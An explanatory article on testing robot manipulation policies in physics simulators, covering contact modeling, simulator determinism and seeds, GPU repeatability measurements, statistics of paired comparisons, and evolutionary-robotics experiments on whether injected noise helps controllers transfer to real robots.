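# Testing robot manipulation in simulation: injected noise, latency and disturbances, and the gap to real robots

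## What a manipulation simulator computes and how it differs from a real robot

In robot manipulation, a machine moves objects, usually with a jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. Roboticists call the program that controls the arm a policy, and it is often a trained neural network. It takes in observations, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs actions, such as a small movement of the gripper. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that works from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cube in the tray."

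Testing a policy on a physical arm is slow because someone has to reset the objects after every attempt, and a bad policy can damage the robot or its surroundings. Researchers therefore do most of their testing in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how the arm and the objects would move and can replay the same scene exactly. To find out how robust a policy is, they deliberately move an object, add error to the camera image, delay the commands or push the arm, and count how often the task still succeeds. How well these results predict success on a physical arm depends on what the simulator computes and what it leaves out.

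### One cube, one tray

For example, a simulated arm in PyBullet, a free simulator controlled from Python, has to put a cube in a tray, with both in reach. *BulletArm* (Wang, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) describes 31 PyBullet tasks, including a nearly identical one called Block in Bowl. A perfect run of Block in Bowl takes 11 actions, and the policy gets at most 50. Each action moves the gripper up to five centimeters along each axis, turns it by up to 45 degrees and sets how far the fingers open.

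An episode is one attempt, which starts when the program resets the scene and ends in success, failure or timeout. During the reset, the program usually places the cube at random. The tester chooses a number, called the seed, that determines this and every other random draw, so reusing a seed reproduces the same starting position.

The episode is divided into control steps, the intervals between one command and the next. Each step begins with an observation. PyBullet can render a camera image that gives the color, depth and object identity for every pixel. It can also return the cube's exact position and orientation on request (Coumans and Bai, 2016, *PyBullet Quickstart Guide*), which no physical camera does. Tests that give the policy the exact position are quite different from tests that give it only the image.

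Suppose the policy now commands the gripper to go down two centimeters. Ordinary geometry converts this into a target angle for each joint, and a motor model converts the targets into torques, the twisting forces at the joints. PyBullet's position mode starts from an error:

error = position gain × (desired position − actual position) + velocity gain × (desired velocity − actual velocity)

The simulator's physics engine then searches for torques that bring this error as close to zero as a maximum force allows.

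Motion itself advances in much shorter intervals, the physics steps, which in PyBullet last 1/240 of a second by default. With 20 commands a second, each control step holds 12 physics steps. In every physics step the engine first runs collision detection, which finds the shapes that touch or overlap, and where. Next it solves for the forces at the contacts, joints and motors. Last comes integration, the update of the motion. Most simulators use a simple rule for this, with Δt for the length of the step:

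new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

Then the policy gets a fresh observation and the cycle repeats.

The program also includes a success checker, a rule that uses the simulator's state to determine whether the task is done. For the tray, it might require the cube's center to lie between the tray walls, its height to match the tray floor and the fingers to be open. BulletArm's tasks give a reward of 1 when their rule holds and 0 otherwise.

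A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks on which different groups can compare their policies. Its main measure is normally the success rate, which is the number of successful episodes divided by the total number of episodes. If the arm gets the cube into the tray in 80 episodes out of 100, the success rate is 80 percent. The same policy can have a different success rate if the range of starting positions, the 50-action limit or the checker changes.

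### Why contact is the hard part

Simulators usually treat the cube and each link of the arm as a rigid body, a shape that never bends or dents. Describing where a free rigid body is takes only six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Its motion is also easy to compute as long as nothing touches anything. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing the acceleration of a humanoid robot with 36 independent directions of movement takes a few microseconds.

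Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform, and nobody can compute these interactions at the scale of a robot. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that physics engines reproduce only the large-scale effects of contact: they stop surfaces from passing through each other, and they take energy out of sliding. In the rules that describe these effects, surfaces can push each other apart only while they touch, and they never pull. The friction force can be at most μ times the pushing force, where μ is the friction coefficient of the two materials. The surfaces stick while friction is below this limit and can slide once it reaches the limit, with friction opposing the sliding.

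These rules are enough to calculate how hard a gripper must press to hold an object. A 100-gram cube weighs about 1 newton. If the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, each finger can support up to half the force it presses with, so two fingers must each press with at least 1 newton. If μ is 0.25, each must press with at least 2 newtons, and a grip of 1.5 newtons per finger drops the cube.

The calculation is hard because it is circular. Whether a contact sticks, slides or opens depends on the velocity at the end of the step, which depends on the forces, which in turn depend on what the contact does. A cube that lands flat in the tray has four corners on the floor with three possibilities each, which makes 81 combinations even without considering the direction of the slide, and a force at one corner changes the motion at the others. Contact solving is the search for forces and velocities that satisfy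 all the rules at once. According to Beker and colleagues, no known method is guaranteed to solve the exact problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The exact problem also doesn't always have a single answer. Four corners can share the weight of a resting cube in many ways, and the solver's internals determine which one it returns.

Contact is also abrupt, and manipulation consists largely of moments of contact. A finger's force on the cube jumps from zero when they touch, so a small difference in when or where they touch can determine whether the robot grips the cube or knocks it.

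### Three engines and the benchmarks that use them

Since the exact problem is so awkward, engines solve an easier one, and they do not all choose the same one.

PyBullet is the Python interface to Bullet, a physics engine with roots in computer graphics. Bullet's usual solver goes through the contacts one at a time, correcting each force based on the current estimates of the others. It repeats this pass until the remaining error is small or it reaches the maximum number of passes. Besides BulletArm, the best-known manipulation benchmarks on PyBullet are Ravens, which covers tabletop rearrangement with a suction gripper, and CALVIN, in which a policy carries out several written instructions in a row.

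MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact," makes contacts slightly soft. This makes the search for contact forces a convex problem, meaning one without false minima, and the softening also ensures that it has exactly one solution. According to MuJoCo's documentation, soft contacts also make it possible to infer forces from motion. For example, if someone pushes on a wall without moving, how hard they push can be inferred from the wall's deformation, but not if the wall is perfectly hard. The softness also causes some unphysical motion, such as a slow slip of objects that the fingers should hold still. OpenAI Gym's robot tasks run on MuJoCo, as do Meta-World and robosuite, two collections of manipulation tasks. LIBERO, a widely used test for VLAs, builds on robosuite.

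PhysX, made by the chip maker Nvidia, runs on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of scenes at once. In Beker and colleagues' classification, it replaces the round limit on friction with a many-sided one, so friction depends somewhat on the direction of sliding. Nvidia's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, uses PhysX, as does SAPIEN, the simulator which the ManiSkill benchmark and SimplerEnv are built on. SimplerEnv's scenes copy particular real robot setups.

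These descriptions are approximate because, as Beker and colleagues warn, every engine has its own modifications. Still, simulating the same cube and tray in two engines produces two different tests. Benchmarks add further differences, and Wang and colleagues point out that even for block stacking, papers use different simulators, arms and block sizes.

### Five sources of the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gap's causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and puts both communication delays and scoring rules in the last group. Separating those two is more useful for manipulation tests and gives five sources: sensing, contact and object properties, motors, timing, and scoring.

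Sensing is perhaps the most familiar difference. A simulated depth camera typically calculates distance from the geometry of the scene, so the cube has sharp edges. A real depth camera loses patches of data at edges, where distance changes abruptly, and its error varies with range and surface. On a real robot, a policy that finds the cube by its outline may therefore find gaps in that outline.

The engine may solve its equations well but use the wrong contact properties or object shapes. If a cube's friction coefficient is set to 0.5 when the real value is 0.25, the 1.5-newton grip from above works in simulation but fails on the real cube. Errors in shape can be more drastic. For collisions, PyBullet by default replaces a detailed surface with its convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping would have. A tray's convex hull has no hollow, so unless the user changes the setting, the cube comes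 to rest on an invisible surface at the height of the rim.

Real motors lag behind their commands, and their gears have backlash, a little free play between the teeth. When a finger joint reverses, the motor turns for a moment before the finger follows. Simulated motors mostly respond immediately. They can also be too strong or too fast. The file that describes a robot lists a maximum force and velocity for each joint, but Coumans and Bai note that PyBullet does not apply these limits automatically.

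By default, PyBullet advances simulated time only when the program calls for the next physics step. If a large policy takes 0.2 seconds to compute an action, no simulated time passes while it does. In that time, a cube on a real conveyor belt running at 10 centimeters a second would move 2 centimeters. Real communication links also add delays and lose messages.

Scoring can also differ between simulation and a real robot. A success check that tests only whether the cube's center is above the tray would pass a cube that is balanced on the rim or still held in the air by the gripper. A person watching a real arm would call both failures. Even a more careful check can depend on information that a laboratory lacks, such as the exact list of collisions.

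A simulator's inaccuracies don't always show up in the results. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the robot. A policy that tolerates the differences between the two settings can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. Errors can also cancel. If the simulated cube is too slippery, which makes the task harder, and the simulated camera is too clean, which makes it easier, the two success rates could agree because the errors offset each other.

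### Random and systematic error

The most common way to make a simulation less perfect is to inject noise, which means adding random numbers to the policy's observations. How much this helps depends on the kind of errors the real robot has.

Imagine that the real camera sits slightly crooked and reports the cube 5 millimeters too far to the left, every time. On top of that, each reading jitters at random, with a standard deviation of 5 millimeters. So

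reading = true position + constant offset + jitter

Averaging reduces the jitter, which is random error, but not the offset, which is systematic. If the jitter is independent from one reading to the next, averaging 25 readings cuts it from 5 millimeters to 1, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The offset stays at 5 millimeters. If a simulation adds only fresh jitter to each reading, a policy can therefore pass the test by averaging and then close its fingers in the wrong place on the real robot.

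The noise that simulators add to sensor readings may also be unrealistic. Many simulators draw it from a Gaussian distribution with constant variance, whereas Aljalbout and colleagues describe real sensor noise as often correlated over time and dependent on motion, lighting and surfaces.

A tester can do better by drawing one offset at the start of each episode and keeping it until the end. The same method works for friction or the cube's weight. It covers systematic errors of unknown size, provided that the true value falls within the range of the draws and the simulator has a parameter for it. A simulator that models the motors without backlash and the cube as rigid has no parameter for backlash or softness, and adding noise to the camera readings does not reproduce the effects of either.

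A policy can also come to depend on the simulator's systematic errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained in simulation may do well there simply by exploiting its inaccuracies. For example, if the simulated cube sticks to the fingers slightly too well, a loose grip succeeds in every training episode. The resulting policy may pass a camera-noise test and still drop the real cube.

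## Repeatable simulation: why tests start from it and where it breaks down

Suppose a policy puts a cube in a tray, but misses the cube when the tester shifts the camera reading by 5 millimeters. On a real arm, the miss could also have happened because someone put the cube back at a slightly different angle or the light changed. In a deterministic simulator, identical inputs always produce identical motion, so the tester can rerun the episode with only the camera reading changed and attribute any difference in the outcome to that change.

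*Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) calls an experiment "repeatable" if the original researchers get similar results when they rerun it, "reproducible" if an independent researcher gets similar results with the original data and setup, and "replicable" if new data or a different setup leads to consistent conclusions. A deterministic simulator gives a strict form of repeatability and makes reproducibility easier, but it does not show that the result would hold in another physics engine, let alone on a physical arm.

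### What a reset has to clear

Simulators that are deterministic in principle can still give different results if the program doesn't reset them fully. In the PyBullet forum thread *Pybullet Deterministic Simulation*, a user named suhail reported simulating the arm of a PR2, a research robot, moving along the same path ten times. The program reset the scene before each attempt, but the results kept changing. When suhail restarted the program, it gave the same results in the same order as the previous run.

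Erwin Coumans, PyBullet's author, replied that PyBullet is "fully 100% deterministic" if the program calls resetSimulation, which removes every object from the world, and then adds the objects in the same order. But suhail had not been calling this function. Moving the objects back to their starting positions is faster but not equivalent.

suhail guessed that resetSimulation resets a random seed. That would fit the pattern, and some engines do use random numbers internally: a reply in the CoppeliaSim forum thread *Physic engines are not deterministic* mentions engines that shuffle the order of their constraints on purpose, so that none gets priority. Leftover contact data would fit the pattern equally well. Coumans and Bai warn that a deterministic restart from a saved state requires the contact points as well as the positions, and that PyBullet's saveWorld command is therefore not sufficient.

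Other engines carry similar hidden data from step to step. MuJoCo's constraint solver starts its search from the previous step's accelerations. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, this starting guess has a negligible effect on the physics, but a tester who resumes from the middle of an episode must restore it to get exactly the same numbers. PhysX recycles memory between scenes, which can change the order in which it processes interactions. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap* therefore advises users to destroy everything and recreate it in the same order.

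The order in which Bullet processes contacts matters because its solver handles them one at a time and stops before reaching an exact solution. If it processes the cube's corners in a different order, it can produce slightly different forces.

Rebuilding a large scene for every episode is slow, so PyBullet also offers the commands saveState and restoreState, which do include the contact points. Coumans reports that unit tests confirm determinism after a restore. The commands cover only the physics, though. In the thread *Saving and restoring full state?*, a user restored a saved state repeatedly and found that the episode's step counter kept running, so the episode ended too early. Coumans advised resetting the counter separately if it was in the Python program. In a robustness test, this bug would make the policy appear to run out of time.

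A tester can catch most of these problems with little effort by running one seed at the start of a session and again after a few hundred other episodes, then comparing the logged positions digit by digit.

### Why repeats of one seed add nothing

If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, running the same seed 100 times produces the same episode 100 times. The success rate is then either 0 or 100 percent, and the runs after the first add no information. With a physical arm, repeated attempts differ slightly because nobody can put a cube back in precisely the same place each time.

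In simulation, the tester has to supply this variation. The standard MuJoCo tasks in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated control tasks, do it by adding Gaussian noise to a fixed initial state.

Some policies also make their own random draws, for example by starting from random numbers and refining them into an action. The tester can fix these draws with a seed, or leave them random to measure how much the policy's behavior varies from an identical start. Even with a fixed seed, the hardware may add a little variation. Albertoni and colleagues note that the graphics cards that run neural networks can introduce nondeterminism.

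### The test loop

A perturbation is a deliberate, measured change to the scene, the observations, the timing, the actions or the physics. The loop below tests one kind of perturbation. The tester first chooses a list of sizes, say 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 millimeters of error in the reported cube position, and a list of seeds, say 1 to 200. For every combination of size and seed, the program does the following:

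1. Clear the simulator completely and load the robot, tray and cube in a fixed order.
2. Use the seed to draw the cube's starting position.
3. Use a second random number generator, also set from the seed, to draw the direction of the error, and multiply this direction by the chosen size.
4. Run the policy until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time.
5. Apply the success checker, and store the result together with the seed, the size and the log of the motion.

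Six sizes and 200 seeds take 1,200 episodes and give six success rates, one for each size.

The second generator in step 3 keeps the perturbation from accidentally changing the scene. A random number generator produces one sequence, so if the scene and the perturbation share a generator, an extra draw for the perturbation can shift all later draws and move the cube. The tester would then be comparing two different scenes. Similarly, older versions of MuJoCo used one generator for both the sensor noise and the random dots in surface textures, so changing the textures changed the noise unless the user reset the seed after loading the model.

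The tester draws only the error's direction at random and then scales it, so that seed 17, for example, has the same cube position and error direction at every error size. The tester can then see at which size that episode begins to fail.

Together, the six rates form a curve of success against perturbation size. Suppose a gripper opens to 80 millimeters and has to close on a 50-millimeter cube, which leaves 15 millimeters to spare on each side. If the policy relies only on the reported position, an error of up to 15 millimeters does no harm in any direction. Beyond that, the result depends on the direction, because only the part of the error along the line on which the fingers close matters (assuming that the fingers still meet the cube). This part stays within 15 millimeters for 54 percent of all directions when the error is 20 millimeters, and for 41 percent when it is 25 millimeters.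 So the curve should stay flat up to 15 millimeters and then drop steeply.

A measured curve that drops much earlier suggests that the policy's own inaccuracy already uses up some of the clearance. If success stays high well past 15 millimeters, the policy may be correcting its approach from later observations, or the simulated fingers may be pushing into the cube without knocking it away. The tester can replay a few of those episodes to find out which. The tester also needs the runs at size zero for comparison, since most policies sometimes fail without any perturbation.

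The loop stays the same for other perturbations. The tester replaces the position error in step 3 with a delay in milliseconds to test latency, or with a force to test pushes.

### What shared seeds gain in a comparison

Testers often want to know which of two policies is better, or how much a perturbation lowers a policy's success rate. Running both conditions on the same seeds makes the answer more precise without adding runs.

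Say policy A succeeds on 160 of 200 seeds and policy B on 140, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error of this difference describes how far it would typically be from the difference over a very large number of seeds. If A and B ran on separate, independent sets of 200 seeds, the two sources of chance would add up:

standard error = √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] = 0.043, or 4.3 points

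If they ran on the same 200 seeds, the tester can also look at each seed separately. Suppose the results are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 130 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 |

On 160 seeds, the two policies have the same outcome, so these seeds contribute a difference of zero. The difference is +1 on the 30 seeds where only A succeeds and −1 on the 10 where only B succeeds. Its average is 20/200, again 10 points, but its standard error is smaller:

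standard error = √[(40/200 − 0.10²) / 200] = 0.031, or 3.1 points

An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is 4 to 16 points with shared seeds and about 1.6 to 18.4 points with independent ones. To get the smaller standard error with independent seeds, the tester would need about 390 per policy instead of 200.

The gain comes from seeds that are hard or easy for both policies, such as those that start the cube near the edge of the arm's reach. If the successes of A and B were unrelated, both would succeed on about 112 seeds (80 percent of 70 percent of 200) rather than 130, and sharing seeds would not help. The gain may therefore be small for very different policies. It tends to be larger when comparing one policy with and without a small perturbation, because most episodes end the same way with and without it.

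Shared seeds also let the tester list the episodes in which only one policy succeeded. The tester can replay these 40 episodes to look for the cause, which is often more useful than knowing how much the two policies' results differ.

All of this assumes that rerunning a policy on the same seeds gives the same outcomes. If a second run of policy A gave different outcomes on, say, 12 seeds, a similar number of the disagreements between A and B could be due to the simulator.

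### Seven simulators on graphics processors

Running many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) puts determinism at risk because of the way computers round numbers.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but still round, and they split a sum among many processing units, whose results can be added in a different order on each run.

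*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in seven GPU simulators. It did not include PyBullet, which runs its physics on the CPU. In the test, a steel ball rolls down a 20-degree wooden slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimeters wide and weighing 5 grams. The researchers built this setup in a laboratory, measured sizes, weights, friction and bounciness, and ran it 16 times. They also ran 16 copies at once in each simulator, all from the same starting state, and repeated this ten times. For the simulations, they fixed the random seeds and turned off all deliberate variation.

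After five seconds, they recorded where the cubes lay. To compare two sets of positions, they paired each cube in one set with a cube in the other so that the total distance between pairs was as small as possible, then averaged those distances. This meant that two cubes swapping places made no difference. They ignored height. The table gives the results in centimeters.

| Simulator | Between copies in one run | Between runs | From the real cubes |
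|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.38 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 | 211.60 |

In Genesis and MJX, all copies and all runs agreed. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the copies differed from each other by more than two cube widths, but a second run reproduced each copy's result. In MuJoCo Playground, the copies agreed within a run, but the runs differed. In MuJoCo Warp and Madrona, both the copies and the runs differed. MJX, MuJoCo Playground and MuJoCo Warp are all GPU versions of MuJoCo or build on one, yet they show three different patterns, so a benchmark's underlying engine isn't enough to predict whether its results will repeat.

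How a tester can use shared seeds depends on the simulator. In Isaac Lab, a seed gives a repeatable result only if it runs in the same copy of the environment each time, so the tester should keep the number of copies and the assignment of seeds to them fixed. In MuJoCo Playground, two conditions run side by side are comparable, but a comparison with an earlier run includes some variation from the simulator. In MuJoCo Warp, neither kind of comparison is reliable, so the tester has to run each condition several times.

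Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences between copies to the order of floating-point operations, and say that contact then amplifies them. Tiny differences can change the order in which the solver handles contacts, which contacts it treats as active and when it stops.

In Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning framework on top of Isaac Sim, copies may also differ because of their position. The simulator lays them out side by side in one large world, and according to an older version of Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* page, rounding errors build up as copies get further from the origin. This would explain why copies differ from each other but repeated runs agree, since each copy is in the same place every time. The page suggests putting all copies at the origin and turning off collisions between them, which reduces performance by around 15 to 50 percent. Position may not be the whole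 explanation, though. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Individual envs are not deterministic?*, two copies matched once the spacing between them was zero, but 36 copies did not always match.

Isaac Lab's runs did not vary, which is consistent with its *Reproducibility and Determinism* page. According to that page, rigid-body simulations give identical results on the same hardware and software version. This guarantee does not cover different hardware, or cloth and soft bodies. The page also warns that if a program changes physics parameters such as friction during a run, the GPU may perform operations in a different order, and the results can diverge for that reason alone. It strongly advises making such changes only during setup. A test that makes the cube slippery halfway through the lift could therefore alter the results through the order of GPU operations as well as through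 the lower friction.

Ordinary settings can also affect repeatability. In the forum thread *Is Isaac Sim non-deterministic?*, a user simulated picking up a small object. The results were repeatable when the collision shape was limited to 32 convex pieces, but varied from run to run when the limit was 64.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Genesis showed no measurable variation of either kind, but in all ten runs its cubes ended up an average of 4.78 centimeters from their real positions, more than twice the width of a cube. A tester who checked only repeatability would miss this error, no matter how many runs they did. ManiSkill's copies disagreed with each other, yet its cubes came closest to the real positions, at 2.52 centimeters.

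This ranking may be unfair to Genesis. A real stack falls slightly differently each time, so the real positions come from 16 different collisions, while Genesis repeated a single collision 16 times. Even if that collision were perfectly realistic, it could not match the spread of the real ones, so some of the 4.78 centimeters may reflect missing variation rather than wrong physics. For the same reason, ManiSkill's unintended scatter may have helped its ranking. A fairer test of Genesis would vary the ball's starting position by as much as it varied in the laboratory.

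According to Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, Madrona's error exceeded 2 meters because its solver produced too little friction in this setup and the cubes kept sliding.

The experiment covers one scene, without a robot, on one graphics card and with one set of software versions. The measured friction values are approximate, and a driver update could change the numbers. The experiment is good evidence that repeatability and accuracy are separate properties, but weaker evidence about which simulator is best for a gripper and a tray.

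### How contact amplifies rounding errors

The rounding errors are tiny, but they matter because small differences can grow exponentially. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this growth quickly leads many physical systems to clearly different trajectories. If a difference of a ten-thousandth of a millimeter doubled every ten physics steps, it would reach a centimeter after about 166 steps, which is 0.7 seconds at PyBullet's default rate.

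Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026), in *PhysLDM*, measured this growth in a GPU solver for soft objects. They simulated dropping a soft tennis racket on the ground five times, using the same GPU and byte-identical inputs. After the first step, the five runs differed by at most 0.02 millimeters. Until the racket reached the ground, its center of mass differed by less than a millimeter across runs. It then came to rest in visibly different poses, with the same point on the racket up to 442 millimeters apart between runs. According to the paper, the solver has to determine which edge or corner touches the ground first, and a microscopic difference can change which one it picks.

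They then replaced the accidental rounding errors with a deliberate change, turning the racket slightly before the drop. The angles ranged from a hundred-millionth to a hundredth of a radian. The final poses differed by about the same amount whatever the angle. The racket can come to rest in several ways, and even the smallest turn was enough to switch it from one to another.

The racket is an extreme case. When Zhang, Xu and Pan ran 300 other scenes twice each, the second run ended within about 1 millimeter of the first in half of them. In 23.7 percent, the difference was more than 1 percent of the object's size, and in 7.7 percent, more than 5 percent. Thin, branching and otherwise non-convex soft objects were the most sensitive. These objects also fell freely. In the cube task, a policy that keeps observing the cube can correct a small deviation before it closes the fingers, and the cube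 can land a centimeter off and still be in the tray. A rigid cube in a gripper is probably less sensitive than a soft racket, though a cube that tips on the rim of the tray may not be.

The tilted-racket experiment also exposes a weakness in the argument for determinism. If a tester shifts the cube by 5 millimeters in a perfectly deterministic simulator and a success turns into a failure, the shift must have caused it. But in a sensitive episode, a shift of a thousandth of a millimeter might have done the same, in which case the failure is no evidence that the policy has trouble with 5-millimeter errors.

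One remedy is to also test a shift that is far too small to matter. Suppose that over 200 seeds this tiny shift turns 6 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes. The success rate stays the same, but 12 episodes are so sensitive that a negligible change flips their outcome. If the 5-millimeter shift turns 15 successes into failures and 3 failures into successes, the success rate falls by 6 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. That drop is evidence of a real effect, though the tester would have to compare the runs seed by seed to find out which of the 15 failures also happen with the tiny shift.

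## Experiments on whether noise in simulation helps a controller work on hardware

A simulator that repeats every episode exactly is useful for testing a policy, but training in one is risky because the policy can come to depend on the repetition. Researchers in evolutionary robotics faced this problem in the early 1990s. They develop controllers (their term for policies) through random variation and selection over many generations. This takes thousands of attempts, so they wanted to run them in simulation. In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. The same year, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey suggested giving the simulation more noise than the real robot has, hoping to blur the simulator's errors.

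### Thirty controllers for a small wheeled robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported an experiment on how much noise works best. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across, with eight infrared sensors that can detect nearby objects and measure light. To simulate it, they wrote equations for the wheels and sensors and fitted the constants to measurements of the real robot.

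Each evolutionary run began with 64 random neural networks. The program scored the networks, bred new ones from the better scorers with random changes, and stopped after 1,000 evaluations. Each evaluation averaged the scores from two attempts of 20 simulated seconds. In the first task, the robot had to drive around a small arena without hitting four cylinders, and a network scored well by driving fast and turning left about as much as right. In the second, the robot had to approach a desk lamp.

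The researchers ran each task with no noise, with roughly Gaussian noise of the size they had measured on the real robot, and with noise of twice that standard deviation. Five runs for each combination of task and noise level gave 30 networks, which they loaded onto the real Khepera. They scored each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and, separately, for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulated behavior.

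| Task | Noise in simulation | Mean quality in simulation | Correspondence in each run | Mean correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | None | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
| Avoid obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
| Avoid obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |
| Seek light | None | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
| Seek light | As measured | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
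| Seek light | Double | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

Over both tasks, the average correspondence was 7.9 with the measured noise, 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with double noise. With ten networks per noise level, the standard error of a difference between two levels is about 0.7 points, so the measured noise's advantage of nearly 2 points is probably not due to chance. But the researchers scored their own experiment subjectively, and they don't mention hiding the noise level from the judges.

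A high correspondence score also doesn't mean that the robot did the task well. One light seeker scored 10 for correspondence but 5 for quality, because the real robot reproduced mediocre behavior from the simulation. The experiment is therefore evidence that realistic noise makes a simulation more predictive, but weaker evidence that it produces better robots.

One network evolved without noise always turned the simulated robot exactly 90 degrees, which took it around the arena indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it couldn't settle into this circuit, and it eventually hit objects because the network was blind on one side.

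A light seeker that evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, its two light readings were slightly too low to drive it forward. In simulation, the noise raised both readings at once often enough to keep the robot moving. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. This network scored 7 for quality in simulation and 2 for correspondence.

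Doubling the noise thus did no better than matching it, and Jakobi and colleagues call their support for Husbands and Harvey's suggestion inconclusive.

### The envelope-of-noise argument

Two years later, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, gave a more precise explanation of the double-noise failure. The extra noise had been present in every trial, so a network could count on it. Jakobi argued that a simulation should instead vary in ways that no controller can count on, and proposed three steps:

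1. List the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to commands, and model them. Jakobi calls these the base set. The simulation will also contain features with no basis in reality, which are there only because the program has to return some value.
2. Vary all of those other features at random from one trial to the next. A controller that uses them will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection will favor controllers that ignore them.
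3. Vary the base set as well, by roughly as much as the model might be wrong. A controller that still succeeds in every trial can handle a range of wheel responses, and the real response should be close enough to that range.

If all three steps succeed, a controller that does well in every trial should work on the real robot, however crude the simulation is. Training then becomes the hard part, because no successful controller evolves if there is too much variation.

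The variation has to happen between trials. The simulation should also include noise within each trial, because real sensors are noisy, but a controller can adapt to that noise if its level is always the same. An example of variation between trials is a camera offset that lasts a whole episode, as opposed to fresh jitter on every reading.

Jakobi first tried the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the corridor, and the robot had to turn toward that side at the junction. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, describes the simulation in detail. The simulated maze had no junction. At the end of the first corridor, the program moved the robot into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening, so the program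 made the sensors facing that stretch of wall return high values in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. It also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 centimeters and added a constant error of up to 1 centimeter per second to the wheel speeds in each trial. An evolved network then completed the real maze in all 60 trials.

The second robot carried a camera and hung from an overhead gantry. It had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square while lamps flashed on and off. Jakobi modeled hardly anything about the lighting. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, the white shapes returned 14 or 15, the black walls returned 0 to 13, and the floor and ceiling could return anything. How the simulation generated values within these ranges varied from trial to trial. The evolved network succeeded in 98 of 100 real trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with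 it on the left. Earlier controllers, which had evolved on the gantry itself, were about 80 percent reliable in suitable light and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

These results are far better than those of 1995, and they are based on counted successes rather than impressions. But each set of trials tested a single network, so 195 successes out of 200 are strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about the method. Jakobi also doesn't report a comparison with networks that evolved without the random variation. On the gantry, the type of network changed too, because the earlier type repeatedly failed to evolve in the new simulation. The experiments can't separate the effect of the variation from that of the better network.

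### Errors outside the range and errors without a parameter

Jakobi's argument depends on the designer knowing what to vary and by how much. If training with the 100-gram cube draws the friction coefficient from too high a range, such as 0.4 to 0.8, a policy that always presses with 1.5 newtons per finger never drops the cube, because even at 0.4 each finger needs only 1.25 newtons. But as in the earlier example, this policy drops a real cube with a coefficient of 0.25. A policy that presses harder whenever the cube starts to slip could hold the real cube. Both policies succeed in every training episode, so training does not favor the second one.

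A value outside the simulated range doesn't always cause failure. The real mazes in Jakobi's experiment had corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimeters wide, and the narrowest was 2 centimeters below the simulated minimum. The robot still succeeded in all 20 trials there, perhaps because steering by the distance to the walls works at any width that leaves enough room.

Errors are harder to deal with when the simulator has no parameter for them. In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to insert pegs into holes by touch alone. Their simulator reported only contacts between the hand and the task's objects, whereas real touch sensors respond to every contact, including fingers touching each other. During training, they varied the direction of the reported force by up to 0.1 radians and its strength by up to 10 percent, but this noise can't add the contacts that the simulator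 leaves out.

Pan and colleagues handled unreliable simulated shear forces, which act sideways along the fingertip, by removing them from the policy's input instead of adding noise. They did this both in simulation and on the robot. This guarantees that the policy ignores the faulty values, as step 2 of Jakobi's method is supposed to, but it also takes away information that the policy could have used. They also changed the real task to fit the simulation, making the holes 10 percent larger than the pegs because tighter pegs jammed in the simulator.

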